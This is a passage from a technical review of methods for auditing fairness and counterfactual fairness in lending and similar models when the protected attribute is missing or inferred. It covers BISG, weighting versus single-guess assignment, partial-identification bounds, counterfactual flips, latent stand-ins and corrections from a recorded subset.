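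The second bracket depends on the person's income, which is the model's input. If the auditor guesses the right number of locals overall, the error equals the covariance between the two brackets, so it depends on how the wrong guesses are related to income.

For example, suppose half the applicants are locals and $U$ is spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 in both groups. The true switch rate is 50 per cent. If the auditor gets a random quarter of the guesses wrong, the measured rate is 44 per cent. If the auditor instead guesses that everyone earning at least 0.8 is a local, a quarter of the guesses are again wrong, but the measured rate is 75 per cent. The average total effect on the decision is wrong by the same amounts, because every switch favours locals. So knowing how accurate the guesses are isn't enough to correct either measure.

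Guessing someone's group wrongly can matter less when the lender's output is a score rather than a decision. If the lender used income itself as the score, the change from immigrant to local would be 0.2 for Bob whichever group the auditor put him in. But the auditor still has to find the size of that change. An auditor who estimates it by comparing the average incomes of the inferred groups gets 0.10 when the errors are random and 0.25 when the guesses are based on income.

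### Inferred race and the size of group gaps

The best-known method of inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which American regulators have used in lending cases. For each race $r$, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname, $s$, who belong to that race by the share of that race who live in the person's area, $g$:

$$q_r = P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r).$$

The probability for each race is its product divided by the sum of the products for all races. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false where relatives live near each other. An auditor can turn the probabilities into a single guess for each person, or use them as weights, so that someone with a 70 per cent probability of being in one group counts as 0.7 of a person in that group and 0.3 in the other.

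Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why assigning each person to their most likely group tends to exaggerate gaps. In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and the lender approves them all. A poor neighbourhood has the reverse mix, and the lender refuses them all. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points, but weighting each applicant by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct 40.

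Weights can also misestimate the gap. In another of their examples, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood it approves 80 per cent of that group and 70 per cent of the others, and in the poor one it approves 30 and 20 per cent. The true gap is 10 points, but single guesses produce an estimate of 46 and weights produce one of about 18. Chen and colleagues prove that the error from weighting comes entirely from the covariance between group and outcome among people with the same proxies. This error is zero if the proxies include all the model's inputs, because a model without randomness then gives everyone with the same proxies the same output.

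The same argument works for the switch rate. With $p_i$ as the probability that person $i$ is a local, the weighted version is

$$\mathrm{SR}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i\,d_i^1 + (1 - p_i)\,d_i^0\big].$$

This is correct on average if the generator is right and the probabilities take account of every feature that the model or the generator uses. In the lender's case, everyone earning less than 0.7 is an immigrant, everyone earning more than 0.9 is a local, and those in between are equally likely to be either. These probabilities give a switch rate of exactly 50 per cent, although the auditor cannot tell which people in the middle switched.

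Surname and address do not meet the condition, because locals may earn more than immigrants with the same surname in the same street. To include income in the probabilities, the auditor needs a dataset with both income and nationality, and could then run the model directly on that dataset. The weights also adjust for differences between the people in that dataset and the lender's applicants.

On real records, the direction of the error depends on the method. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded race, and inferred race from the census tract alone. Assigning applicants a single guessed race overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by the probability of each race understated them. Requiring more confidence before making a guess increased the overstatement and excluded more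 applicants, from 6.5 per cent at a 50 per cent threshold to 63 per cent at a 90 per cent threshold.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) separate two causes of error that can have opposite effects. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to average car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and sex. A version of BISG that also uses first names labelled 65 per cent of the black voters correctly and 32 per cent as white.

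By recorded race, the average premium was 2.66 dollars a month higher for black voters than for white voters. Mixing the groups shrinks this gap. If $n_{k \to j}$ people from group $k$ are labelled $j$, and $\beta_k$ is the true average for group $k$, the average for those labelled $j$ becomes

$$\tilde{\beta}_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k}{\sum_k n_{k \to j}}.$$

Measured from the true white average, this gives 2.08 dollars for people labelled black and 0.37 for people labelled white, a gap of 1.71. But when Xin and colleagues compared the actual premiums of the inferred groups, the gap was 3.42 dollars. An auditor who knew only the error rates would therefore have expected the inferred gap to be too small, when it was in fact too large. Errors were larger in areas whose racial mix differed more from the state's, and they were still associated with premiums after adjustment for that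 mix and for local income, poverty and unemployment. These data are a severe test, though, because location determines much of both the inferred race and the premium.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two datasets that cannot be linked person by person. One contains decisions and proxies for the protected attribute, and the other contains the proxies and the attribute itself. They prove that many different gaps between groups are consistent with both datasets unless unrealistically strong conditions hold, and they derive the narrowest range that contains all of these gaps.

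The range can be very wide. In Chen's example with the lender that favours the disadvantaged group, an auditor who knows only each neighbourhood's approval rate and racial mix could conclude only that the gap lies between 94 points in favour of the advantaged group and 14 points against it. In the example where everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, the gap can only be 40 points. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to mortgage lending and to doses of the drug warfarin, and found that stronger proxies narrowed the ranges.

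They cover only group measures, but the same reasoning applies to the switch rate. Suppose 100 applicants live in one postal area. According to the generator, 30 of them would switch only if they are locals, 20 only if they are immigrants, and 50 in neither case. If the auditor knows that 60 of the 100 are locals, but not which ones, the switch rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. If 95 are locals, it is between 25 and 35 per cent. These ranges assume a perfect generator, so any doubt about the income equation widens them.

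*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) measures group gaps another way, by quantification, which means estimating how many people in a set belong to a group without reliably classifying each person. Quantification would also suit the switch rate, because the auditor only needs to know how many of the 30 applicants and how many of the 20 are locals, not which ones.

### Counterfactual flips

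Cornacchia and colleagues also rely on an inferred attribute when they count counterfactual flips. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a decision model without the protected attribute.
2. Train a group classifier to predict the attribute from the same features.
3. For each refused applicant, generate 100 altered records that the decision model approves. One search method builds new records, and another picks real records from the dataset.
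4. Run the group classifier on the original and altered records, and count how often its answer changes.

For a refused applicant $x$ with altered records $c_1, \dots, c_k$, and with $g$ as the group classifier, the share of flips is

$$\mathrm{CFlips}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[g(c_i) \ne g(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers average this within each group and report the gap between the two averages.

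They tested the method on census incomes (Adult), German credit records (German) and crime levels in American communities (Crime). Each Crime record describes a community, and its "race" is that of the group with the most recorded crimes there. The table gives the range of gaps, in percentage points, across seven ordinary decision models.

| Data | Attribute | Accuracy of the group classifier | Gap with newly built records | Gap with real records |
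|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | sex | 84.6% | 67–74 | 76–79 |
| Adult, related features removed | sex | 74.4% | 18–92 | 8–89 |
| Crime | race | 94.5% | 70–82 | 66–79 |
| German | sex | 69.0% | 4–39 | 22–37 |

On Adult and Crime, refused members of the disadvantaged group usually had to take on features typical of the other group to be accepted. Removing the features most closely related to sex, race, age or marital status reduced the gap for some models and increased it for others. The German results are weak evidence because the test set had only 100 people. Of these, 69 per cent were men, so labelling everyone a man would have been as accurate as the group classifier. The gap also depends on the search method. On Adult, a model trained to hide sex had a gap of 8 points when the search built new records and 54 points when it used real ones.

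This test runs in the opposite direction from the total effect, so the two can give opposite results. Suppose nationality has no effect on income, but locals earn more because they are older. Changing an immigrant's nationality would then never change the lender's decision, so the total effect is zero. Yet raising a refused immigrant's income could make the group classifier label her a local, which counts as a flip. Now suppose nationality adds 0.2 to income, but the group classifier relies mainly on the language an applicant writes in. Raising her income then causes no flip, even though her nationality may be why she was refused.

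The method also needs recorded attributes. Cornacchia and colleagues trained the group classifier on recorded sex or race. Their companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), keeps only the refused applicants whose group the classifier identifies correctly, so it also requires records for the applicants under audit.

The companion paper also offers a version that gives more weight to small changes. It ranks the altered records, with the closest to the original generally first, and divides the weight of those that did not flip by the total weight:

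$$\mathrm{nDCCF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{j}\big(1 - \mathrm{flip}_j\big)/\log_2(j + 1)}{\sum_{j} 1/\log_2(j + 1)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{flip}_j$ is 1 if the record ranked $j$ flipped. With three altered records, the score is 0.53 if only the closest flips and 0.77 if only the furthest does. Weighting flips by rank addresses the objection that a large enough change to a record would make almost anyone look like a different person, but the score still measures resemblance, not the effect of the attribute.

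### A latent stand-in for the attribute

In *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2021) train fair models without a recorded protected attribute. They infer a set of hidden numbers, $z$, to stand in for it, using a variational autoencoder, a type of network that others have used to generate counterfactual records.

For the Adult data, Grari and colleagues assume that sex does not affect race, age or native country but does affect education, type of employer and the remaining features. The network compresses each person's features and recorded income into $z$, then uses $z$, race, age and native country to reconstruct income and the features that sex affects. A penalty discourages any association between $z$ and those three features, so that $z$ holds only information that cannot be predicted from them. They then train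 the final model with another penalty on any dependence between its predictions and $z$.

They tested the method on Adult and on credit default records, using the recorded attribute only for evaluation. On Adult, the lower group's rate of positive predictions rose from 29.5 to 83.1 per cent of the higher group's, and accuracy fell slightly. They also tested equalized odds, but not the total effect or the switch rate.

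The stand-in represents sex only if sex is among the hidden causes of the features and the network captures it. The method does not separate sex from other hidden causes, such as talent or family wealth. Grari and colleagues accept this, and prove that if $z$ contains the attribute, a prediction's dependence on the attribute cannot exceed its dependence on $z$. Removing all dependence on $z$ is therefore enough for demographic parity, but the model may also lose legitimate information.

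A counterfactual requires separating the protected attribute from the other background factors, which $z$ does not do. In the income equation, the hidden part of Bob's income is $0.2N + U = 0.4$, the same as for an immigrant with $U = 0.4$. An auditor who knows only this sum cannot change $N$ while keeping $U$ fixed. Grari and colleagues distinguish their aim from counterfactual fairness, for which a network has to infer background factors that are independent of the attribute.

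Fairwos, a method described in a survey by Wang and colleagues, pursues counterfactual fairness with an inferred stand-in for the protected attribute. It works on networks of connected people and looks for real people in the data who could serve as each other's counterfactuals. According to the survey, its developers evaluated it by accuracy and two group fairness measures. A small gap between groups does not show that the method matched people with the right counterfactuals.

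### Uncertainty about the attribute in recent work

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to account for uncertainty about the protected attribute when computing the total effect or the counterfactual confusion matrix. Wang and colleagues state that measures that count changed predictions cannot be applied directly when demographic information is incomplete. The intervals of Valério and colleagues account for uncertainty about the causal graph, and the bounds in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* account for uncertainty about the equations, but both start from recorded attributes. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* needs the attribute during training and for every new prediction. Xin and colleagues study errors in the attribute, but for gaps between groups.

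An auditor could draw each person's nationality at random according to its probability, compute the switch rate, and repeat this many times to get an interval. The interval would reflect the randomness of the draws but leave out errors in the probabilities, which could matter more. With 10,000 applicants, of whom 5,000 have a decision that depends on the draw and are equally likely to be locals or immigrants, 95 per cent of the results would lie within about 0.7 percentage points of their average. But if the probabilities were too high by 0.1 for the 2,500 people who switch only as locals, that average would be wrong by 2.5 points.

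### When some people have a record

Google's *Fairness* course recommends counterfactual fairness when group membership is recorded for only some people, such as 6 of 100 university applicants in its example. The course considers demographic parity and equality of opportunity infeasible in this case. It suggests finding a majority applicant and a minority applicant who are identical in every other respect, and checking that the model gives them the same prediction.

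This matched-pair test holds all other features equal, unlike Kusner's definition. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that ignoring the links between features in this way makes counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

An unaware model passes automatically, as it does with the "naive" generator, unless its outputs are partly random or the auditor missed a difference in some input when matching the pair.

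Partial records can support a counterfactual audit, as the course says, but the auditor doesn't need matched pairs. The auditor can run each person with a recorded attribute through a generator individually. If these people are a random sample, their switch rate estimates the rate for everyone. A large enough sample also supports group measures, even if it is only 6 per cent of the applicants.

An auditor who has to collect the records can save effort by calculating $d_i^1$ and $d_i^0$ first. If they are equal, the person's nationality doesn't affect the switch rate. The lender's auditor therefore only has to ask for the nationality of people who earn from 0.6 up to 1.0, who make up three quarters of the applicants in the earlier example.

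Volunteers are a less reliable source. Suppose 1,000 applicants earn between 0.8 and 1.0 and half of them are locals, so half would switch. If 60 per cent of the locals and 20 per cent of the immigrants state their nationality, the auditor gets answers from 300 locals and 100 immigrants and estimates that 75 per cent would switch. Weighting the answers by income does not help if the locals and immigrants have the same incomes. Weighting works only when willingness to answer depends on recorded features and not on the attribute itself.

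A random subset also helps an auditor who is using an inferred attribute. According to *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), a small sample with known labels can supply the error rates of the guesses. For the switch rate, the auditor would need separate error rates at different incomes, because of the covariance described earlier. It is simpler to correct the switch rate directly:

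$$\mathrm{SR}_{\text{corrected}} = \widehat{\mathrm{SR}}_{\text{everyone}} + \big(\mathrm{SR}_{\text{subset}} - \widehat{\mathrm{SR}}_{\text{subset}}\big).$$

The terms with a hat use guesses, and $\mathrm{SR}_{\text{subset}}$ uses recorded attributes. The auditor who guessed nationality from income found a switch rate of 75 per cent. If the guesses give 74 per cent in a random subset of 400 people and the records give 49, the corrected rate is $75 + 49 - 74 = 50$ per cent. The corrected rate is right on average, however bad the guesses are, if the subset is random and the generator is sound. But bad guesses make the correction less worthwhile. Here the margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.9 using the 400 records alone.
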